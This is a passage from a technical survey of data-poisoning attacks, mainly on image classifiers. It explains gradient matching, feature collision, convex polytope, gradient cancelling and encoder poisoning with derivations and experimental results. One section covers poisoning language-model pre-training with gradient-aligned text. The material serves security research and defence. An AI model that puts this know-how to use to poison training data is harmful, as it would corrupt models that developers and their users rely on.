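Suppose the gradient of the goal's loss is $g_a=(3,4)$ and the poison gradient is $g_p=(4,3)$. Their inner product is 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is $24/25=0.96$. A gradient descent step along $-g_p$ with learning rate 0.01 lowers the goal's loss by about 0.24. A poison gradient of the same length pointing along $g_a$ would lower it by about 0.25. These estimates ignore the curvature of the goal's loss. If that loss curves upwards by $h$ in every direction, the first step lowers it by $0.24-0.00125h$, which is about 0.239 for $h=1$ and zero for $h=192$.

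The victim also trains on clean examples, which usually far outnumber the poisoned ones. With 1% poison, the average gradient is $0.99\,g_c+0.01\,g_p$, where $g_c$ is the gradient from the clean data. The poison in the example then adds only 0.24 to the inner product with $g_a$, and the clean data cancel this if $g_a^{\top}g_c$ is about $-0.24$. So a small budget can be enough only if the clean gradient is short, as it is late in training, or nearly perpendicular to the goal's gradient.

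### The cosine objective

Ideally, the poison gradient would equal the goal gradient at every set of parameters the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues considered this infeasible because the length of the gradients varies dramatically during training. Their 2020 attack matches only the direction, by minimising

$$\mathcal{B}(P)=1-\frac{g_a^{\top}g_p(P)}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_p(P)\|}$$

over the permitted edits, with the model's parameters fixed. The value is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. In the example above it is 0.04. For small, narrow networks, the researchers found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients could give a stronger attack.

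A weakness of the cosine is that it ignores the magnitude of the poison gradient. A poison gradient of $(0.003,0.004)$ has a cosine of 1 with the goal's gradient of $(3,4)$, but a step along it with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the goal's loss by only 0.00025.

To update the poison, the attacker differentiates the poisoned images' training gradient with respect to their pixels. This requires a trained model and the images to be edited, but not the rest of the training set. Each update also takes less computation when the attacker edits fewer images.

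### The missing Hessian and the missing path

Up to a constant factor, the derivative of $g_a^{\top}g_p$ with respect to the poison is $g_a^{\top}M$, where $M$ is the mixed derivative from the bi-level problem. The implicit hypergradient is $g_a^{\top}H^{-1}M$. An attacker who maximises the inner product therefore replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. Liao and colleagues criticise this shortcut as equivalent to unrolling a single step.

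Like short unrolling, matching gradients at a fixed model underestimates the effect of poison that pushes the model in a nearly flat direction, where a small training gradient eventually moves the parameters a long way.

Gradient matching also ignores the rest of the training path. Both gradients change as the parameters change, and an alignment of 0.96 at one model could be negative at the next. Geiping and colleagues adapted a classical result on descent methods to show what would have to hold. Let $g$ be the full training gradient at some step, $\gamma$ its angle to $g_a$, and $C$ an upper limit on the curvature of the goal's loss. Then

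$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\alpha g)\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\|g_a\|\|g\|\cos\gamma+\frac{\alpha^2C}{2}\|g\|^2,$$

and the goal's loss falls at every step smaller than $2\|g_a\|\cos\gamma/(C\|g\|)$. In their result, if the steps are small enough and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the victim's training converges to a stationary point of the attacker's objective. That point need not be one where the target receives the wrong label.

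The researchers acknowledge that their strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned as the parameters change, because the attacker optimises the alignment for only one set of parameters. They defend the assumption by considering an attacker who can edit images without limit. The best poison is then a copy of the target under the wrong label, and its gradient matches the gradient of the attacker's goal at every set of parameters. An attacker limited to slight edits might still achieve some of this match across parameters.

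They also measured the average cosine between the training gradient and the goal gradient while training one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18. Early on, it was positive for both. It then turned negative for the clean model, whose training was pushing the target away from the wrong label, but stayed positive for the poisoned one. This shows that the gradients can stay aligned through a full training run, but one poisoned model is not enough to show how often they do.

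### Retraining on ImageNet

In their 2020 ImageNet experiments, Geiping and colleagues computed the poison with a publicly available trained network instead of training their own. They drew ten random target images, each with a random wrong class, and edited training images from that class. They ran 250 updates from each of eight random starting points and kept the poison with the best alignment. They then trained a new network from random parameters on each poisoned dataset.

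The attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases, each with one retraining, when the attacker could alter 0.05% of the images (about 640) by at most 8 per colour value. With only ten cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The downloaded network had been trained on the clean version of the same dataset, which gave the attacker a very close surrogate.

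Computing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison, which simulates short stretches of training, would need more than 500 days for the same task. Goldblum and colleagues say this efficiency made possible the first targeted attack on ImageNet models trained from scratch.

The fixed-model attack also did better in a direct comparison on CIFAR-10. With 1% poison and changes of up to 16 per colour value, it succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, while MetaPoison succeeded in 42.5%. MetaPoison's creators had tuned it for a tighter pixel limit combined with colour shifts, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, MetaPoison's simulation of a few training steps gave it no advantage in this test, which is evidence that extra simulation does not always improve the poison.

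The attack worked in every trial when the victim left the images unaltered, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim randomly cropped and flipped them and the attacker had not accounted for this. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while optimising the poison, which makes the poison more robust without simulating any training.

The choice of surrogate model also mattered. On the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 1% poison and an edit limit of 8, poison computed on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against the same architecture but in only 8% against VGG11, an older and simpler design. Using six surrogates of three architectures raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also tried one target on Google's commercial image-classification service, with a looser limit on the edits. The wrong label became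 the top prediction in one of five training runs.

### Replacing the second derivative

Gradient matching still requires a second derivative, because the attacker differentiates a gradient. *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Zheng and Li, 2021) derives an attack that avoids it. The derivation starts from the extra change that an edit $\delta$ causes in the goal's loss at the next training step, approximately $-\alpha\,g_a^{\top}M\delta$. The attacker should therefore move the poison in the direction $M^{\top}g_a$.

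They approximate this direction by comparing two models. One has the current parameters, and the other has moved a small distance $s$ towards the goal. For each, the attacker computes the ordinary gradient of the poison's training loss with respect to its pixels, written $\nabla_PL$. The difference gives

$$M^{\top}g_a\approx\frac{\nabla_PL(\theta)-\nabla_PL(\theta-s\,g_a)}{s}.$$

For example, a single poisoned point with loss $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$ has gradient $(\theta x-y)\theta=2$ with respect to $x$ at $\theta=2$, $x=1$ and $y=1$. If $g_a=1$ and $s=0.001$, the second model has $\theta=1.999$ and a gradient of 1.997001. The difference between the two gradients, divided by $s$, is 2.999, close to the exact mixed derivative of 3.

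On larger networks, this took about half as long as MetaPoison. Updating 500 poisoned images on VGG-13 took 36.4 seconds, compared with 71.7 for MetaPoison. Zheng and Li tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget, using three target images on each of three architectures and retraining ten models from scratch for each combination. The attack succeeded in 88 of the 90 retrainings. When the surrogate had a different architecture from the retrained model, the success rate was between 75% and 88%.

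These rates do not isolate the effect of the gradient rule, because the poisoned images also contained a faint overlay of the target. Without the overlay, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of trials, but in those trials the attacker only had to make the model choose any wrong class and could change each pixel by twice as much. Zheng and Li's derivation uses a fixed model, but they trained their eight surrogate models further after each update of the poison, so the complete attack is not strictly a one-shot approximation.

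### Building data from a malicious gradient

In some forms of distributed training, participants compute gradients on their own machines and send them to a central server, so a malicious participant can send any gradient. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether a participant who can send only data could do the same damage. They chose a harmful gradient and then searched for images that would produce it.

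Similar searches can recover private training images from the gradients they produced. A solution must exist there because a real image produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may have no matching image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients.

Some harmful gradients are also too long to imitate easily. If 1% of a batch is poison and the attacker wants the average gradient to point backwards, the poison gradient must be at least 99 times as long as the clean one. This attack reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, when the attacker could send gradients directly, but it slowed training only slightly when the attacker was limited to sending images.

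A less extreme attack, which starts from the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's usual variation, worked better. With 1% poison and stochastic gradient descent, three of four training runs of a small convolutional network diverged, even though every poisoned image had valid pixel values. Against Adam, which normalises its steps, the same attack only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%, and the model reached its best accuracy two epochs later.

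Bouaziz and colleagues gave their attacker worst-case access. The attacker knows the victim's current weights before each step, computes new poison for that step and adds it to the batch. Someone who edits a dataset before training begins cannot do this. Because the attacker recomputes the gradients at every step, the experiment does not assume that alignment lasts. It shows how much harm images can do when they are computed from up-to-date gradients, but not whether computing the poison once is enough.

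### From images to language-model pre-training

With text, the attacker again has to choose whole tokens instead of making small changes. Choosing 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136 gives about $10^{1201}$ possible texts, and the gradient with respect to a token does not show which other token would be better. Finding the best text is an integer program, an optimisation over discrete choices, and no exact method can solve one this large.

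*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the problem by optimising a mixture of tokens at each position, as Rosser and colleagues later did for children's stories. *Winter Soldier* used Gumbel-Softmax, which draws random mixtures that the attacker can differentiate through. After aligning the gradients, it sampled actual tokens according to the optimised weights, which usually produces nonsensical text.

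Gradient matching can help the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody trained a model on it. The owner chooses a random prompt and a random response, leaves that pair out of the dataset, and adds text that produces a similar gradient to the pair. If a suspect model later ranks the tokens of the response unusually high after the prompt, the owner has evidence that its developer used the data.

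The researchers tested this on language models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They computed the poison on a clean trained model, then trained new models from different random parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. The strongest result, for the largest model, had a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. This is the probability that a model trained without the poison would rank the response tokens so highly. The poisoned models showed no significant loss of performance on standard benchmarks.

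Such a tiny p-value shows that the effect is real, but not that the model reliably gives the response. A random token has a 0.04% chance of being among a model's 20 most likely predictions. If four one-token responses were all in the top 20, the p-value would be about $3\times10^{-14}$, even if the model never ranked any of them first.

The prompts were also relatively easy targets. Bouaziz and colleagues made them unlike ordinary text so that the clean data would not interfere, which keeps the clean gradient from cancelling the poison's gradient. Changing an answer that a model has learned from thousands of documents would probably be harder.

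The experiment nevertheless supports the fixed-model view better than repeating the last few steps of training would, because every test involved a full new training run. It also ruled out the simpler explanation that the model had merely learned which words occur together, a possibility because the poison in the published example repeats several words from the prompt. In a test on the 360-million-parameter model, poison that planted only pairs of prompt and response tokens achieved a p-value of $10^{-4}$ at best, while gradient matching reached $10^{-14}$. Inserting the complete prompt and response worked even better, but a developer can block that more easily because the sequence appears word for word in the training data.

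Larger surrogates produced better poison. Against a victim with 135 million parameters, the p-value was $8\times10^{-4}$ with a surrogate of the same size and $3\times10^{-11}$ with one of 1.4 billion. The owner has to train or obtain the surrogate and must use the victim's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A standard quality classifier rated all the poisoned texts as low quality, so a developer who filters the data with that classifier would remove them.

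### Using the current parameters

The crudest approximation uses the current parameters in place of the retrained ones. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used it to attack models that adjust themselves to each batch of unlabelled inputs before making predictions. An attacker who contributes some of the inputs in a batch can affect the predictions for other users' inputs. The inner problem is usually a single gradient step on a small part of the model, so it changes the parameters little. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored that step when optimising the malicious inputs.

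Holding the parameters fixed would fail completely in ordinary poisoning, because it makes the hypergradient zero. It works here because the models also recompute the mean and variance of their internal values for each batch. The malicious inputs change those statistics, and therefore the predictions for the other inputs, without any gradient step. For models that don't use batch statistics, Wu and colleagues had to restore the gradient step. Their targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on a corrupted version of ImageNet when 5% of each batch was malicious.

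Su, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such tests can exaggerate the danger. In these tests, the attacker sees the other users' inputs and the model's current weights, and can tailor the malicious inputs to that one batch without corrupting the adaptation that carries over to later batches. Their own attack instead uses a surrogate trained to imitate the model's answers to the attacker's queries. This attack worked about as well as one using the true weights, but in their benchmarks the adaptive models were more robust to existing attacks than researchers had believed.

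When many users adapt a shared model together, the attacker can also predict the next version from earlier ones. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks using predicted parameters with attacks using the true ones. In one of its strongest attacks, on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, honest users' accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% with the predicted parameters and to 77.4% with the true ones. The attacker had to predict only one round ahead, whereas a model trained from scratch takes thousands of steps after the attacker has finished the poison.

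## The case for aiming at chosen features or parameters

An attacker can also first choose where the poisoned examples should lie in the encoder's representation, or which parameters the victim should end up with, and then search for data that produce that result. Because this target stays fixed during the search, the attacker never has to retrain a model. The approach assumes that the right data largely determine the outcome of training, whatever path the training takes.

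### Feature collision

In a feature collision, an image looks like one class but has the representation of another. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built a targeted attack on this idea. The attacker picks a target image $t$, such as a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should wrongly give it, such as a dog. With $f$ as the encoder, the poison is

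$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison's representation towards the target's, and the second keeps the poison close to the base image, a picture of a dog. The search alternates between a gradient step on the first term and a step that averages the result with the base image. This is a clean-label attack because the poison still looks like a dog to the people who label it.

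A head trained on clean data would classify the poison as a fish. When the victim trains a new head with the poison labelled as a dog, the head's boundary has to rotate until the poison is on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too. Suppose the retrained head scores dog above fish by $m>0$ at the poison, and let $w$ be the difference between its weights for the two classes. Because the head is linear, the same score at the target is

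$$m+w^{\top}\big(f(t)-f(p)\big)\;\ge\;m-\|w\|\,\|f(t)-f(p)\|.$$

If the new head fits the poison with margin $m=2$ and has $\|w\|=0.5$, it classifies the target as a dog whenever the two representations are less than 4 units apart. The attacker doesn't need to predict the new head, as long as its margin on the poison is large enough.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's task, in which a head on a frozen encoder classifies images as dogs or fish. For each of 1,099 targets, they added one poisoned image and trained the head from random weights. Every attack succeeded, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch. Koh and Liang's influence-function attack flipped 57% of its targets with one edited image, even though it used the victim's training data and retrained the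 head after every round. Feature collision needs only the encoder and the two images.

The perfect score is partly due to the small dataset. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, the head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison. With many more examples than weights, the head might misclassify the poison, and the target would then still be classified correctly. Simulating the head's training can also improve the poison. Mehra and Hamm's penalty method, which does this, succeeded more often than feature collision at equal distortion.

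### What happens when the encoder trains too

The argument fails if the victim also updates the encoder, because training can then fit the poison by changing its representation instead of moving the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small image network that they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then retrained in full. Before retraining, a poisoned frog and the target airplane had nearly the same representation. Afterwards, the poisoned frog's representation was back among those of the other frogs, while the target's remained among those of the other airplanes and the boundary had hardly moved.

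To keep the target and the poisons together during retraining, they blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each base image before the collision search, and used 50 different base images. Separating the target from all of these at once is harder for the network. About 60% of attacks then succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the targets were airplanes and the poisons were frogs, 53% of attacks succeeded on randomly chosen airplanes and 70% on those that the clean model classified least confidently. The decision boundary again stayed where it was, but this time retraining moved the target's representation in among the frogs. Removing one ingredient at a time showed that the attack needed the overlay, the variety of base images and the collision search.

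Feature collision can still work after the victim updates the encoder if the attacker uses 50 poisoned images and overlays the target on each. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that it fails in this setting, which is true of a single poisoned image but too strong for the 50-image version. The overlay makes the attack less of a pure feature collision, since each poison contains visible traces of the target. A collision is also not necessary for poisoning to succeed. In fine-tuning experiments, *MetaPoison* (2020) reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 by simulating short stretches of training, and the target crossed the decision boundary without having shared a representation with the poison.

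### Surrounding the target

Collisions also depend on the attacker knowing the encoder, because two images with the same representation in one network may have quite different ones in another. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can try to make the poison collide with the target in several surrogate encoders at once, but each encoder adds hundreds or thousands of numbers to match. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that recognisable parts of the target then tend to appear in the poison, such as a fish's tail on a picture of a hook.

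Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisoned images. Suppose the target's representation is a weighted average of the poisons' representations,

$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge0,\qquad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

A linear head's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its scores at those points. If one class scores 1 higher than another at one poison and 3 higher at a second, it scores 2 higher at their midpoint. So if the target is a weighted average of the poisons in feature space, every linear head that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label, even if no poison is near the target. If the target is not such an average, some linear head separates it from all the poisons.

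With $m$ surrogate encoders $f_1,\dots,f_m$, the attacker minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_j c_j^{(i)}f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

over both the images and the weights $c_j^{(i)}$, which may differ between encoders. Zhu and colleagues also switched off random units in the surrogates at each step, which produces many slightly different networks without storing them.

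The guarantee applies only if the target is inside the region. Five points in a space with hundreds of dimensions enclose no volume, so in an unfamiliar encoder the target will almost certainly lie outside. In practice the attack relies on the target being close enough to the region, and more of the space is close to a region than to a single point.

Zhu and colleagues tested the polytope attack on CIFAR-10 with 18 surrogate models and 50 target frog images, placing five poisoned ship images among the 500 used to train the head. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time against each of the eight victim architectures, two of which were not among the surrogates. The polytope attack reached or came close to 50% against most of them. It still transferred when the surrogates and the victim had no training images in common.

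Almost every attack failed when the victim retrained the whole network. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target in the representations at several layers of the network, not only the last. The success rate rose above 60% for architectures included among the surrogates, but GoogLeNet, which differs more from them, remained very difficult to attack.

Once the target has crossed the edge of the region, little in the polytope search moves it further in, so a small difference between encoders can put it back outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixed every weight at $1/k$, which pulls the average of the poisons' representations towards the target. This raised the success rate by 7.44% on average with frozen encoders and by 26.75% when the victim trained the whole network. Zhu and colleagues had left the weights free to give the search more room, but here that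 seems to have weakened the poison. Making ten poisoned images also took 603 minutes with free weights, compared with seven with fixed ones.

Results on networks trained from scratch are mixed. Aghakhani and colleagues cite the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which their own attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 26% for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, their attack came first with 44%, 12 points ahead of gradient matching. The geometric argument does not explain the TinyImageNet result, because there is no reason to expect a network trained from new random parameters to reproduce the surrogates' representations.

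### Gradient cancelling

An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has no single target to surround, but can choose a bad set of parameters $\hat\theta$ and look for data that make training stop there. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call their version gradient cancelling. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean data at $\hat\theta$, $g_p(P)$ the average gradient of the poison there, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The attacker minimises

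$$\frac12\big\|g_c+\varepsilon\,g_p(P)\big\|^2.$$

If this reaches zero, the clean and poisoned gradients cancel, and gradient descent started at $\hat\theta$ would not move. Since $\hat\theta$ stays fixed, the attacker computes the clean gradient $g_c$ only once. Gradient cancelling has to get both the direction and the length of the poison's gradient right at a bad model, whereas gradient matching uses only its direction at a good model.

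The earlier example of an average has an exact solution. If 99 clean values average 10 and the attacker wants the trained estimate to be $\hat\theta$, the gradients cancel when the one poisoned value is $\hat\theta+99(\hat\theta-10)$. The poisoned value must be 110 for an estimate of 11 and 1,010 for an estimate of 20. The attacker can reach any estimate with a single value if its size is unlimited. Lu and colleagues prove the same for least-squares regression in general.

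Classifiers are harder to steer. In two-class logistic regression, write $u$ for the score that the target model gives an example's correct label. The inner product of $\hat\theta$ with that example's gradient is $-u/(1+e^u)$, which is never below about $-0.278$. The poison can therefore cancel a positive inner product $\hat\theta^{\top}g_c$ only if

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\frac{\hat\theta^{\top}g_c}{0.278}.$$

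Below this threshold no poison works, however extreme. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds that an example is positive, and the clean data are two positive examples and one negative. Training sets the parameter to $\log2$. To double it to $\log4$, the attacker needs four positives for each negative and so must add two positives, a budget of 67% of the clean data. The formula gives a threshold of 66%. Both models label everything positive, so the attack would only make the model more confident.

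An attacker can do more damage with the same amount of poison by choosing target parameters that give less confident predictions. When Lu and colleagues halved the target parameters of a logistic regression on MNIST, which left its predicted labels unchanged, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 44.11 points instead of 22.97.

They found their target parameters by directly editing a trained model's weights, with a limit on the relative size of the change. A change of 0.5 lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 24.78 points. The poison from total gradient descent ascent moved the parameters further, by 0.74, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. The table gives the results with 3% poison, after training from scratch.

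| Model and data | Drop at the target parameters | Gradient cancelling | Total gradient descent ascent | Gradient matching | Threshold $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 22.97 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 108% |

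Much of this advantage depends on images with values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the convolutional network's accuracy drop shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points. In the 2025 comparison by Engstrom and colleagues, which required valid pixels, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than one point.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

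Like the single-level reformulation, gradient cancelling can settle on parameters that training never reaches, because the gradient is zero at many points besides the one where training ends. For example, a model with one parameter $\theta$ and the training loss $\frac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has the gradient $\theta^3-\theta$, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. An attacker who aims for 0 has chosen a local maximum. A run that starts at 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves away from 0, with the distance growing by about 10% per step at first, and ends at 1. An attacker who aims for −1 has chosen a minimum, but a run that starts at 0.5 still ends at 1.

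The attacker could rule out a maximum by checking that the loss curves upwards in every direction at $\hat\theta$. Lu and colleagues mention that one could add curvature or stability to their definition of a reachable model, which requires only a zero gradient. Neither condition would ensure that a training run from random parameters ends near $\hat\theta$ rather than near another minimum. In flat directions, even a small remaining gradient can mean that the minimum is far from $\hat\theta$. If a gradient of 0.001 remains where the curvature is 0.0001, the minimum is about 10 units away.

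The models trained with 3% poison cannot have reached their target parameters. The thresholds in the table use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found to be the better guide in practice. The limit they prove for several classes is about 4 times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet, but it is still above 9% for every model in the table. The gradient at the target parameters was therefore not zero, and the poison did its damage by moving training to some other bad model. So gradient cancelling is useful for finding harmful data, but its success with small budgets is not evidence that an attacker can choose the final parameters.

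With a budget equal to the threshold, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 19.98 points, close to the target's drop of 21.69. This fits the theory better, although two networks can have the same accuracy and very different parameters. The attacker also had to add more images than the clean dataset contained.

### Poisoning a head on a frozen encoder

When the victim trains only a linear head, the loss is convex, so a head with zero gradient is a minimum and ordinary training approaches it. This removes the objection that the attacker's chosen parameters might be a maximum, or that training might settle in a different minimum. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used this case to study what other obstacles the attacker faces.

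The two main experiments used different encoders. In the experiment called fine-tuning, the encoder was a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 without labels. The victim then trained a head on the same images with labels, which reached a clean accuracy of 89.71%. In the transfer experiment, the encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with another contrastive method, and a head trained on CIFAR-10 reached 93.03%.

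With a 3% budget, or 1,500 added images, unconstrained gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points in fine-tuning and 39.35 in transfer learning. But the poisoned images had values about 100 times the normal size in fine-tuning and 290 times in transfer learning, which an ordinary image file could not store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the normal range and penalised distance from real images, the drops shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. These constraints reduced the attack's effect by about 27 points in fine-tuning, compared with about 10 in their earlier experiments on whole networks.

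To make the search easier, they split it into three stages, which they call a feature-targeted attack:

1. Edit the weights of a trained head directly to obtain a bad target head $\hat\omega$.
2. Treat the representations as the dataset, and find poisoned representations $\zeta$ whose gradient cancels the clean gradient at $\hat\omega$.
3. Find images $P$ that produce those representations while staying close to real images $B$.

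For the third stage they tried two methods. One trains a decoder, a network that turns representations back into images. Good reconstructions required shortcuts that feed details of the original image into the decoder, and these details largely drowned out the poison. The other method, feature matching, adapts feature collision by aiming at a computed representation instead of a target image's:

$$\min_P\;\frac12\|f(P)-\zeta\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\|P-B\|^2.$$

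For each poisoned representation, the search starts from the training image with the nearest representation and uses that image's label. This makes the images easier to find, but an example's gradient depends on its label, so changing the label can undo part of the cancellation.

The next table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points. A budget of 100% means as many poisoned images as clean ones.

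| What the attacker does | Fine-tuning, 3% | Fine-tuning, 100% | Transfer, 3% | Transfer, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the head with the target head | 36.71 | 36.71 | 43.50 | 43.50 |
| Adds poisoned representations directly | 36.61 | 37.56 | 43.02 | 43.02 |
| Gradient cancelling, unconstrained images | 29.54 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 43.55 |
| Gradient cancelling, constrained images | 2.50 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 16.98 |
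| Total gradient descent ascent, constrained images | 2.19 | 11.05 | 3.32 | 13.06 |
| Three stages, decoder | 4.22 | 17.46 | 5.11 | 18.97 |
| Three stages, feature matching, $\beta=0.25$ | 6.30 | 20.54 | 21.53 | 42.34 |
| Three stages, feature matching, $\beta=0.1$ | 12.44 | 24.57 | 33.45 | 43.40 |

An attacker who could add representations directly would do almost as much damage as one who overwrote the head, even with a 3% budget. Choosing a bad head and cancelling the gradient therefore both work. The difficulty is finding acceptable images with the required representations. In fine-tuning, those representations were only slightly larger than normal ones, but no method found realistic images that produced them exactly.

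Feature matching with $\beta=0.25$ kept fine-tuning images within the normal range of values, so its 6.30 points are a fair improvement on 2.50. With $\beta=0.1$ the values reached about three times the normal size, and people could easily spot the images.

The larger drops in transfer learning are misleading. With $\beta=0.25$, 181 of the 1,500 images had abnormally large values. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop shrank from 21.53 to 7.21 points. With $\beta=0.1$, the same filtering reduced it from 33.45 to 6.65 points, so the looser constraint gave no advantage against a victim who removed such images.

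Feature matching also did better in other tests, but by a smaller margin. With a 3% budget and the outliers removed, it lowered accuracy by 6.33 points on a vision transformer and 7.05 on a CLIP image encoder, compared with 4.28 and 4.39 for constrained gradient cancelling. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images labelled for cancer, the drops were 15.33 and 11.03 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that heads are more vulnerable when the new images differ more from the encoder's training data. However, the tissue experiment had only 5,000 training images, a tenth of the number in CIFAR-10, which could also explain the larger drops.

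### Slight edits to every image

Lu and colleagues also tested unlearnable examples, for which the attacker makes a small change $\delta$ to every training image. The version they used chooses changes that make the training labels easy to predict:

$$\min_\omega\min_\delta\;L_{\text{head}}\big(\omega;f(D+\delta)\big).$$

The model can fit its training set by relying on the added noise, and learns little that helps with clean images. The attacker minimises the same loss that training does, so the attacker can alternate between updating the noise and updating the model's weights, without working out how the noise would change a retrained model.

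Earlier work had found that such noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93% on a network trained from random parameters. When Lu and colleagues started from the SimCLR encoder and updated every layer, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 68.79%. With the encoder frozen, it fell by 7.55 points, from 89.71% to 82.16%, and in transfer learning it fell by 7.88 points. Editing all 50,000 images thus did little more harm in fine-tuning than adding 1,500 images made by feature matching.

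Lu and colleagues suggest freezing the encoder as a possible defence against unlearnable examples. In their fine-tuning experiment, doing so would have lowered the victim's accuracy by 5.5 points on clean data and raised it by 13.4 points on poisoned data.

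## Approximations for poisoning the training of an encoder

Freezing the encoder protects a victim only if the encoder is clean. An attacker who poisons the encoder's training data faces a three-level problem, because the poison affects the encoder's training and the encoder affects the head's later training. Researchers have simplified this problem in several ways, usually by removing the head and then replacing the encoder's training with a substitute.

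### Replacing the head with a similarity score

PoisonedEncoder, the 2022 attack by Liu and colleagues, targets an encoder that a provider trains without labels. For a target image $t$, the attacker collects a set $R$ of reference images, which are ordinary pictures from the class that the later head should wrongly choose. The bi-level problem is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\cos\big(f_{\phi^*(P)}(t),\,f_{\phi^*(P)}(r)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^*(P)\in\arg\min_\phi L_{\text{enc}}(\phi;U\cup P),$$

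where $\cos$ is the same similarity measure as in SimCLR's loss. If the target's representation is close to those of the reference images, a head that recognises the reference images will probably give the target the same label, as in a feature collision. The attacker therefore doesn't have to train a head or know the labelled data for the later task.

This replacement is less accurate when the head is bad at recognising the chosen class. With STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as the later task, the attack succeeded in all nine trials for most choices of class, but in one of nine for dogs and five of nine for monkeys. The head correctly classified 49.5% of real dogs and 54.2% of real monkeys, compared with 71.5% of all images. Because the head misclassifies about half of real dogs, it will often also misclassify a target whose representation resembles a dog's.

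### Letting training pair the images

The attacker still has to influence the encoder's training, but knows too little about it to compute a hypergradient. Instead of optimising the poison, Liu and colleagues use a fixed construction that combines the target with a reference image in each poisoned image. SimCLR trains the encoder to produce similar features for two random crops of the same image. When one crop shows mostly the target and the other mostly the reference image, the victim's training makes the features of the two images more similar, as the attacker wants.

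Crops that separate the two images completely are rare. In the experiments, each crop covered a random share of the image between 8% and 100%. If the crops are square and every share is equally likely, the two crops fall entirely within opposite halves about once in 600 pairs. Over 300 epochs with 500 poisoned images, that still gives about 250 such pairs, along with many more in which the crops only partly overlap. Without random cropping, the success rate dropped from 80% to 10%. This fits the explanation, but the encoder also became much worse, with the head's accuracy falling to 39.1%.

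The construction needs no surrogate model, gradients or training runs. Liu and colleagues compared it with gradient matching adapted to the contrastive loss and with an older attack that blends the target with reference images. The success rates below are for 1% poison and are only rough estimates, because each comes from ten trials.

| Encoder's training data | Later task | Gradient matching | Blending | PoisonedEncoder |
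|---|---|---|---|---|
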